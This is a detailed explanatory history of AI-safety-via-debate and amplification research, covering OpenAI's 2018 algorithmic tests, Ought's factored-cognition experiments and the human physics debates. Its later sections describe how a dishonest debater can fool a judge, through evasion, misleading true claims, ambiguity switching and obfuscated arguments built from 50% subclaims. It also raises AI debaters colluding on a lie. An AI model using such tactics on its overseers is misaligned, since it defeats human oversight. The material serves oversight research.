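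Statistical knowledge raises a similar problem. To defend a figure for the average height of everyone on Earth, Alice would have to keep splitting the population in half, as with the primes, which takes about 33 rounds. Irving knew a shortcut for averages: pick a person at random and score each claim by how far it was from that person's height. He had no settled answer for a forecaster who has studied years of weather records and predicts rain by intuition. That intuition is close to the kind of knowledge Dai thought amplification would lose.

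Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not produce honest debaters or keep them honest. Both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. The paper also acknowledged that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. It discussed rewarding both debaters for honesty, but there was no definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two models that shared a reward could agree on a lie.

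Irving was also concerned about the model that stands in for the human judge. The plan assumes that judging is easier than debating. If the judge model needs human-level understanding before it can supervise, developers must first align the judge, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that this was unresolved.

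## Amplification tested on five algorithmic tasks, October 2018

OpenAI published its first tests of amplification on 22 October 2018, five months after the debate paper. In its announcement, OpenAI said the idea was in its "very early stages" and that it was presenting preliminary work because the method might one day scale to much harder tasks. The tests used small puzzles that an ordinary computer program can solve exactly, but the researchers pretended not to have that program. They tested whether a model could learn to solve whole puzzles given only a way of breaking them into pieces. They aimed only to match the performance of supervised learning on the true answers.

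### Four processes at once

X needed millions of training examples, far too many for a person to work through. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H', to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answers a question Q with X's help, and the computer records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer A.
2. Training adjusts H' to predict H's subquestions and final answers from these records.
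3. H' takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions. This combined system is Amplify^H'(X), and it produces pairs of questions and answers.
4. Training adjusts X to give the answer A when it sees Q on its own.

In these experiments H was a short hand-written program, but the researchers queried it as rarely as they could, as they would have if H had been a person.

H' has an easier job than X, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies. But it has to keep learning how H responds as the assistant changes, because H receives mostly nonsense early in training and mostly correct replies later.

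X and H also have different access to the facts that come with each puzzle, such as a list of links between points. X reads all the facts at once, whereas H and H' can only look up one at a time, and each lookup returns a correct answer. The researchers had real tasks in mind, such as answering questions about a hundred-page design document that H could consult in small parts. X could also read the facts once and then answer many questions about them, which made training about ten times faster.

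### The five puzzles

| Task | What X sees | Question | How H breaks it up | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation of 64 items | Where does item x end up after k steps? | Take half the steps, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
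| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six bits | What is the total over all strings that match `0**1*0`? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first wildcard, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask how far it is from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Union find | 64 points in 8 separate trees, with one labelled point in each | Which label belongs to x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, and ask again from there | 20,000 |

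Permutation powering is the easiest to follow by hand. A permutation σ sends each item in a list to an item in the same list, and no two items go to the same place. Take eight items, the size at which training began, and suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1. (The other three items, 4, 6 and 8, form a loop of their own.) σ^13(1) is the item reached by starting at 1 and applying σ 13 times. H knows two rules, one for even powers and one for odd powers:

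σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, H uses the second rule with k = 6.

| H's subquestion | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is σ^6(1)? | X | 3 |
| What is σ^6(3)? | X | 5 |
| What is σ(5)? | Lookup | 2 |

H answers 2, and X is then trained to output 2 for σ^13(1) without any subquestions. X can supply the two sixth powers because it has already been trained on similar questions. When the question was σ^6(1), H asked X for σ^3(1), which is 2, and then for σ^3(2), which is 3. H can find cubes without X by looking up three single steps.

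If H follows the rules all the way down, the 13th power takes 13 lookups and the 63rd takes 63, so the rules alone save nothing. The saving comes from X, which learns to answer directly. The researchers used the decomposition only to produce training data, so X didn't have to halve the power and was free to find a completely different method that processes the whole permutation at once.

### Nearly as fast as learning from true answers

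The researchers compared amplification with a model that learned from the true answers. X learned to solve all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised model. Training took about twice as much computation per question, because amplification has to produce the answers that supervised learning is given. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H', and training then used it about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them. A second machine produced the answers in parallel, so this did not add to the training time.

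The larger difference was in how much data an expert would have had to supply. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per task, roughly a thousandth as many. Christiano and colleagues expected that learning to decompose a task would still require much less data than learning the whole task, but they did not expect the same ratio. H's rules here fit on a few lines. For a realistic task, H' might have to be a high-quality language model, which would need many more examples.

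The paper did not compare amplification with a model that trains on its own answers to slightly harder puzzles without breaking them into parts. That comparison matters because this simpler method can work surprisingly well. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues taught a small model to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards, and then had it label its own training examples with one more digit each round. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. But on multiplication and mazes, errors built up until training failed, unless the researchers filtered out suspect answers.

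In November 2026, Shin, Chen and colleagues published a closer comparison in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, which cites the 2018 paper as a precedent. They trained small models on increasingly hard puzzles, using either the model's direct answers or answers assembled from its solutions to smaller pieces. On addition and on finding routes through a grid, training on direct answers gave little or no improvement, while training on assembled answers took the models well beyond their starting range. Decomposition therefore probably contributed to the 2018 results as well.

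### A moving target

X learns from the combined system Amplify^H'(X), which changes whenever X does. At first the system can compute only squares and cubes of the permutation. Once X has learned those, the system can compute powers from 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63. At each level, X was less accurate than the system it was imitating. The system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct replies from X at once.

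Losses like these could have ruined the method. Suppose X miscopies 1% of the answers it is trained on at each level, the errors are independent, and any wrong reply makes the final answer wrong. X is then right 99% of the time on squares and cubes and 97% of the time one level up. By the fifth level, its answer depends on copying correctly 31 times, so it is right only 73% of the time (0.99^31). In the experiments, X kept training on the lower levels while it learned the higher ones, so the early errors shrank.

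Shin and colleagues measured how much a model's initial accuracy affected its later performance. In their grid puzzle, a model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds, while one that started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

Shortest path was a harder test of stability than permutation powering, because H's method is partly circular. To find the first step from x to y, H starts by asking X that same question. H then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbour of x, and rejects any candidate that x doesn't link to. If both candidates remain, H asks X about distances and keeps the one that looks closer to y. X's early answers are worthless, so progress has to start with random neighbours that happen to be good steps. This task also took the most queries to H.

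A curriculum helped to keep training on course. It began with puzzles of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the combined system, so deciding when to increase the size didn't require knowing the correct answers. Half the new puzzles were of the current size and most of the rest were smaller. X's accuracy dropped after each increase and then recovered. Supervised learning also needed a curriculum, so the need wasn't specific to amplification.

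The other device was a smoothed copy of X that answered the subquestions from H'. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches of training data, so one bad update to X had little immediate effect on the next training examples. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable, and it barely slowed learning.

Richard Möhn later adapted the code to test what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he added errors and found that the smoothed X became more reliable than the combined system it learned from. This is encouraging because it means distillation can remove some errors as well as add them. But Möhn used a tiny model on easy tasks and wrote that the experiments yielded few other insights. Scattered mistakes are also easier to ignore than a mistake that H makes every time.

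### What the tests could have refuted

X did not stall at the second level, drift into answers that were consistent but wrong, or need a hundred times as many steps as supervised learning. Any of these failures would have counted seriously against amplification, because the conditions were about as easy as anyone could make them. Christiano had doubted whether amplification would be stable, and for small puzzles, at least, it was.

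It was still an easy test of stability. There was no external reward, but every lookup returned a true fact and H's rules for combining facts were correct. Together these determine the right answer to a permutation puzzle, just as the rules of Go determine who has won. A city planner has no guarantee that the ridership forecast at the bottom of the tree is accurate, or that they are combining it correctly with everything else.

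Shin and colleagues show that a faulty rule for combining answers can make a model worse with training. Their models added long numbers by adding blocks of digits separately and joining the results. This works for 1133 + 2244, where the blocks give 33 and 77, which join to make 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks correctly give 33 and 105, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405. Trained on such answers, the models improved for a while and then got worse, until the researchers removed the sums in which a digit carried from one block to the next. Real decompositions can fail in the same way. OpenAI's example was defending a computer network, where H would consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. If H forgets to consider the interaction, the network can still be open to attack even if the answers about servers and routers are perfect.

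The researchers also chose the training questions so that every useful subquestion came up often. For permutations, they made each of the five levels equally common. If they had drawn the power at random from 2 to 63, only about 3% of questions would have been squares or cubes, on which everything else depends. On a real task, designers would have to work out which subquestions will matter. Gaps in the training questions can lower accuracy even when the model knows all the pieces. When Shin and colleagues had a language model write chains of two to six computer commands, it got 88% right if it had practised all of the commands in combination, but 46% if it had only practised them singly.

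Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, described the 2018 paper as the only one that had implemented the method, and noted further limits. The 2018 team had trained a new model for each task, and each task broke down into smaller tasks of the same kind. A question about transit, by contrast, breaks down into questions about geology, interest rates and commuting habits, and a single X would have to learn to answer them all. Distillation can also fail no matter how good the decomposition is. For example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one step, even when trained on correct answers. The 2018 team had chosen tasks that could be learned through supervised learning, so their results don't show what happens when X cannot learn to do what the combined system can.

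Evans and colleagues proposed training one model on many kinds of decomposition, starting with school mathematics. A standard model trained on correct answers to mathematics problems scored 76% on problems similar to its training problems and 50% on larger ones, which left room for amplification to help. Evans and colleagues were not working on the project themselves and were looking for collaborators.

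Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test human decomposition of tasks. The experiments also did not test whether X would have good intentions, because H was a fixed program with no values to pass on and X had no way to flatter or mislead it. Reinforcement learning was left out too, though Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the combined system and train X to maximise it.

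The paper offered an argument, but no evidence, that human decomposition would work. Copies of X don't have to work together efficiently, because X can learn from ten copies that do even 10% better than one. Organisations often outperform individuals, even though their members have careers and rivalries to manage and can't easily share out some tasks that copies of X could work on one after another. The comparison with organisations is weaker than it looks, though, because people in them spend years learning their work and absorb much that nobody writes down as a question. Evans and colleagues called it a "strong assumption" that people can always break a task into slightly easier ones. OpenAI had kept people out of the first tests because they would introduce complications, and it planned to bring them in later.

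## Experiments with people in place of models, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI could not simply add people to its 2018 tests of amplification, because a person needs an assistant that understands ordinary language, and models of the time were poor at this. In 2019 Ought, a research non-profit with Christiano on its board, built a system that used GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to split up questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last. The system looked up the parts on Google and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, GPT-2's steps matched a person's 15% of the time.

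Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should study debate using people instead of waiting for better models. The open questions about debate concerned human judgment, so two people could argue in place of the models while a third judged. Interface designers already used a similar method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software, though nobody would be hidden in these debates.

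Irving and Askell most wanted to know whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They expected debate to reduce bias in judges who change their minds when somebody points out a bias, and to increase it in judges who welcome any argument for what they already believe. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it. They took encouragement from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which had found that some amateurs consistently out-predicted many professionals and that training and teamwork improved forecasts. They hoped that researchers could similarly find or train "superjudges".

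Experiments with people can easily make debate look better than it is. In OpenAI's online game with photographs of cats and dogs, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People struggle to invent details that fast, so the liar would lose, but a model might not struggle. Experts are also imperfect substitutes for a deceptive model, since many have only practised telling the truth. The honest side may win just because the liar was bad at lying. Irving and Askell thought a failure might be easier to believe than a success, because they expected alignment to get harder as models improved.

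Irving and Askell had already tried a few debates between experts at OpenAI. One was about whether random numbers let computers solve more problems efficiently. A layperson who sat in misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Every judge picked the honest expert, including several who only read the transcript. Two debates are too few to show that the questions made the difference. They wrote in the blog post accompanying their paper that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to take the work further.

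### Answering questions in pieces

Ought had started earlier, by testing amplification's main assumption about people. This hypothesis, called factored cognition, is that hard thinking can be split into small pieces, each done by someone who does not see the whole. In the first half of 2018, Ought built Mosaic, a web application for answering a question by writing subquestions and combining the answers. At first, people tried it only informally and on their own, so the person answering a subquestion usually knew what it was for.

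Late that year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of them, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, generally with 90 seconds for each piece of a question. One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but a team working on it in pieces needed at least one to two hours, so most questions were unfinished when the session ended.

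A parallel project called Relay dropped the requirement to write subquestions. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes for the next person. In about 47 hours of work, participants solved 4 of 40 puzzles.

Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The sessions gave little basis for a stronger conclusion, because a team that ran out of time may have been slow rather than incapable. The 90-second limit also made participants frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write.

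### Judging experts instead of answering

In March 2019 Ought switched its participants from producing answers in pieces to judging experts' answers in pieces. If an expert or a model can already answer a question, people only need to judge the answer's quality, without rebuilding it by decomposition. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. Ought had also found that producing an answer to any interesting question took an enormous tree of subquestions.

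The last reason was that training a model that cannot copy people exactly requires information about which of its imperfect attempts is better. A judgment provides this information, unlike a demonstration, and reinforcement learning can use it as a reward.

The new experiments used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer, one honest and the other plausible but wrong. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a different judge then used the same procedure to decide which of those answers was honest. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything.

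By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. In the most extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. To get debates to finish, Ought had the two experts agree on one branch of the tree to explore and defer to each other on the rest, which made the game more like debate.

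Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by competing, much as a program learns Go. Many of the strategies they tried depended on the details of this game and would not have carried over to other questions. Ought decided to have its own staff design the strategies and test them on small trees first.

### Arguments about movie reviews

The small-tree experiment removed the conversation between judge and experts. Ought reported it in January 2020 in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert who worked for Ought read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was right or at least 90% sure was wrong. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, as subclaims supported by quotations from the review.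 A second expert picked quotations that undermined the case.

Each judge saw one step of the argument but not the review. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim and the subclaims, and estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

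Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 claims, 24 of them true and 25 false. It compared arguments averaging about four steps with two simpler conditions, in which judges saw either the claim alone or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| What judges evaluated | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
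| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw the full arguments accepted one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The 100% in the first row is based on only two accepted claims.

These figures are also the most favourable Ought could find. It chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. For the full arguments, the chosen rule took almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step and failed the step if that estimate was below 23%. A more ordinary rule took the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and failed any step below 50%. Under that rule,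 only 59% of verdicts were correct, and 60% of accepted claims were true.

The evidence that judges caught some invalid arguments doesn't depend entirely on the cut-off. By the quarter-way measure, nine of the false claims had a step that scored below 25%, compared with one of the true claims. But judges disagreed widely about whether the same step was sound, even in arguments of only one to five steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were mostly above 50% even for false claims. Ought had expected that asking several people would smooth out occasional errors, but it hadn't expected so much disagreement.

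Disagreement matters more as arguments get longer, because every step has to pass. If judges wrongly fail a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim with five steps passes 59% of the time, and one with a hundred steps almost never passes. More lenient judges would pass more true claims but also let more bad steps through.

Ought examined the mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations described them as "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older, and one had graduated from college, but no short quotation was enough to show this, and the rules did not let the rebutting expert explain it in their own words. In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad about a film's political message, but the subclaims established only that the reviewer was glad the film had spread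 abroad despite a ban in China. Judges missed the gap, and again nobody could show it with a quotation.

Letting experts write rebuttals would probably have prevented some of these errors, so they point to flaws in the experiment's design more than in factored cognition. The rejections of true claims are harder to blame on the design. A review on Ebert's site praised one film by describing two or three scenes at length, and no single sentence conveyed the praise. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 about conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none convincing alone, and here the problem arose in a page-long review.

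The experiment had other flaws. The employee who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it, and had instructions to pick claims that suited arguments of this length. Some judges saw several steps of one argument. Most importantly for factored cognition, the experiment did not show that adding a layer of subclaims helped. The difference between 65% and 69% is too small to mean much, and some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read.

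### Why Ought turned to forecasting

Ought had finished these experiments by the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, initially a tool for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still described factored cognition and debate as "yet unproven" and called forecasting a "proving ground" for delegating thinking to machines.

In 2022 Ought explained more fully why it now worked through a product. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the staff often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or would have worked on a simpler task, and their findings "seemed brittle". With a product, they could choose tasks that people needed done. By then Elicit was an assistant for finding and summarising research papers, and Ought called its design an implementation of factored cognition. To answer whether a medical trial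 was double-blind, for example, Elicit might have models check separately whether the participants and the researchers knew who had received the placebo.

### Debates about physics

Experiments with people are easier to organise for debate than for amplification. As Barnes told Filan, a tree with 30 questions needs 30 people if no one is to see the whole tree, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

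*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes the debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues organised at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They imagined a physicist paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist would have little reason to work carefully and could get away with being wrong. If a set of rules could not make honesty the physicist's best policy, it was unlikely to work on a model that knew more physics than anyone.

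The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but that most people get wrong. One is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.) One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one by any means. The team wanted questions that the debaters understood thoroughly, so it dropped one about slinkies because nobody could explain what the videos showed.

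At first, debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged the transcripts. The workers rushed, so the team brought in very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spend about an hour on a debate. Debates still did not work reliably.

The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Neither its report nor the December 2020 follow-up, *Debate update* by Barnes and Christiano, gives a success rate, so nobody outside the team can tell how close it came. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for their work, which was closer to playing the game strategically, seeing what went wrong and changing the rules. That is a reasonable way to find faults, but it gives much weaker evidence that a given change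 fixed one.

Some of the problems came from the experimental set-up. Workers recruited through Positly, another online service, also judged poorly, partly because they did not pay attention. Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test, which accepted people who got all five critical reasoning questions right but at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful judges who still found the puzzles hard. Some puzzles were also worded so loosely that even the debaters were unsure of the answer. The team added a question definer, who knew no more physics than the judges and decided what the question meant without seeing the debate or the answer.

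### Evasion and misleading implications

Other faults would remain even with perfect judges and perfectly worded questions. Debate is supposed to narrow a dispute until the judge can check one small claim, but in free-form debates the dishonest side could avoid committing to a definite claim. In one example from Barnes and colleagues, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then asked a separate question. The judge soon lost track of which objections had been answered.

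The team replaced free-form debate with rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then had another 250 to object to the other's argument. Each could concede or contest an objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. Writing simultaneously kept either side from dictating how to frame the problem, which dishonest debaters had often done to their advantage.

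The rounds gave the dishonest debater a new way to mislead, by making claims that are each true but together suggest something false. The honest debater has to choose one claim to dispute, and none of them is wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims in that round really support. The honest debater can choose that question as the next subject and explain why the true claims mislead.

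In a smaller change, judges decided which of two answers to a question was better, rather than whether a claim was true. This avoided arguments over what counts as true.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to handle. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sits lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step was attacked by switching to the meaning that made it true. Honest debaters often failed to explain the trick to a judge in 250 characters, and the team expected this to be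 harder with less familiar concepts.

Its answer was cross-examination, which grew out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, a colleague at OpenAI. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, for example whether "the iceberg" included the air. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If the copies consistently answer that the air is excluded, the honest debater can attack the conclusion that the tub overflows. If their answers differ, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

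In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems a judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes every PSPACE problem and allows the proof of a "yes" to be exponentially long. A single step in such a calculation can involve more data than the judge could read. Cross-examination in effect commits the dishonest debater to all of that data in advance, so the honest debater can show the judge only the few pieces in dispute. Like the original result, this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

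Because researchers can't copy a person as they can a model, the human version let a debater who got an unexpected answer return to the earlier statement and replay the debate from there. This required good faith from both players, including the one playing the liar, who could otherwise have kept sending the debate back forever. The researchers also designed a version with teams of two, in which a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question, but they had not tried it when they wrote their first report.

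Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they were less sure how it would affect training. A dishonest debater would want its answers to match those of its own saved copies but be unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of the same model. The team thought the game probably had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might never settle.

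### Loops and probabilities

A debate needs a way to decide which disagreement the next round is about. If a random draw gives each side that choice half the time, the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they choose, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. Suppose each choice loses a debater 2 points and exposing a flaw earns 20. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can make several choices and still gain points overall, whereas a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses points each time and never finds a flaw to make up for them. If neither side is willing to give up the points, the debate ends.

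Honest debaters also need to be able to say that they are unsure. If the right probability that a claim is true is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, rewarding whoever is closer to the outcome favours the dishonest debater 98 times in 100. The team instead proposed a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by stating their real probabilities. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 fewer when it is false, which averages to nearly 0.09 fewer.

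The probability of one claim can also depend on whether another is true. An honest debater may know that two claims cannot both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a 50% chance leaves out the fact that they conflict. The revised rules let the debater give the first claim a 50% chance and the second a 0% chance if the first is true.

All these rules required the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, which was true by design in the experiments. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would remain the best strategy even if both debaters lied, as long as it beat every lie. But a model in training may begin by lying on both sides, and if judges reliably favour only complete honesty, it would get little reward for becoming slightly more honest.

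By December 2020 the team had proposed a fix for each of these faults, but had found none for long arguments in which neither debater could locate the error.

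## The obfuscated arguments problem and the answers to it

Barnes and Christiano gave the name "obfuscated arguments" to arguments in which a few false steps among a great many true ones make the conclusion wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being mistaken.

The judge can't reject every argument like this, because some sound arguments look the same. If a true conclusion depends on hundreds of steps, a dishonest debater can insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks it is probably free of errors and another who thinks it probably isn't. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct, as all of them are in the sound one.

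### An argument about a 617-digit number

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has smaller prime factors. It does, and fast tests can show this without finding the factors. The honest debater runs such a test and defends it with a two-step proof, first that a lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the test is always right about such numbers.

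The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that the number being debated has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger. Both debaters know that at least one of these two claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could find a factor by repeating the question with different values of X, and a widely used form of encryption depends on factoring being too hard.

The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range in half. After about 2,000 rounds, each claim is about a single number, and a judge can check it by division. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ such claims, and at most two are false. In the 2018 example about counting primes, Bob always knew which half contained the wrong count because he was assumed to have unlimited computing power, but here the honest debater has to guess.

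Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is correct, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence against the opponent. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. But Barnes and Christiano thought the arguments would be harder to tell apart in realistic cases, and pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

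### Claims with a 50% chance of being true

Their more general construction needs no special mathematics. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks another claim, A, that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. In formal logic, "A implies F" (written A ⇒ F) is false only when A is true and F is false. So the implication is false if A is true, and otherwise A is the false step. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step to attack.

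The debater then defends each step in the same way, using two more claims, B and C, that also have a 50% chance of being true. If A, B and C are independent, the four new claims have these chances of being false:

| Claim | What it supports | When it is false | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A | A is false and B is true | 25% |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A | A and B are both false | 25% |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A ⇒ F | A and C are both true | 25% |
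| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A ⇒ F | A is true and C is false | 25% |

Exactly one of the four claims is false. Each further level doubles the number of claims and halves the chance that any particular one is false, so after d levels the chance is 1 in 2^d. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true. The dishonest debater says the claim under discussion is certain, the honest one says it is 99.9% likely to be true, and the judge has to decide who is closer.

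The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

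Barnes and Christiano believed they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. Their examples included puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and in each they saw no easier way to find the mistake than to check every claim. For comparison, they also wrote out parts of two honest arguments, which already had around 30 claims with less than half of each expanded. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between roughly 100% and 96%, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

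This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the team had not systematically checked whether other physics experts could find the flaws. An expert might also sense that an argument was suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano worried that this feeling would often come from having solved many similar problems and would be hard to justify to a layperson in a debate.

Years before Barnes and Christiano's work, Irving and others had pointed out that debate might fail if playing it well took too much computation, and Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no practical system would play perfectly. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations, in a way that was hard to distinguish from honest play. This suggested a general strategy for dishonest debaters. Earlier, the problem had seemed like it might come up only in special circumstances.

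### From NEXP to MA

The discovery greatly reduced what researchers could expect from the theory. With cross-examination, debaters with unlimited computing power could solve any problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. For a question 100 characters long, that could mean a proof with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The researchers had hoped that real models, despite their limits, would have compact ways of thinking about such long arguments and could use these to direct a judge to the parts that mattered.

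If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, Barnes and Christiano concluded, a judge can trust only conclusions in the much smaller class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin offers a proof and Arthur, who has limited time but can make random choices, checks it. A problem is in MA if it meets two conditions:

- When the answer is "yes", there is a proof of polynomial length that Arthur accepts more than two-thirds of the time.
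- When the answer is "no", Arthur accepts any supposed proof less than one-third of the time.

Arthur can make mistakes rare by repeating the check. But Merlin must be able to write down the whole proof, and if he can, a debate adds little. As Barnes and Christiano noted, the debaters could write out their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a person could check every step.

Random checks work for arguments that stay sound unless many of their steps are wrong. If an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are false, checking 44 random steps will expose a bad one 99% of the time. If a single false step among a million is enough to make the argument fail, a judge would have to check 990,000 steps to be equally sure. Debate could therefore still help people judge arguments too long to follow unaided, but only if those arguments are robust, or small compared with the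 computation available for training. The authors believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, steps that a layperson could check. Some of that confidence comes from patterns in data, which is a separate obstacle for debate.

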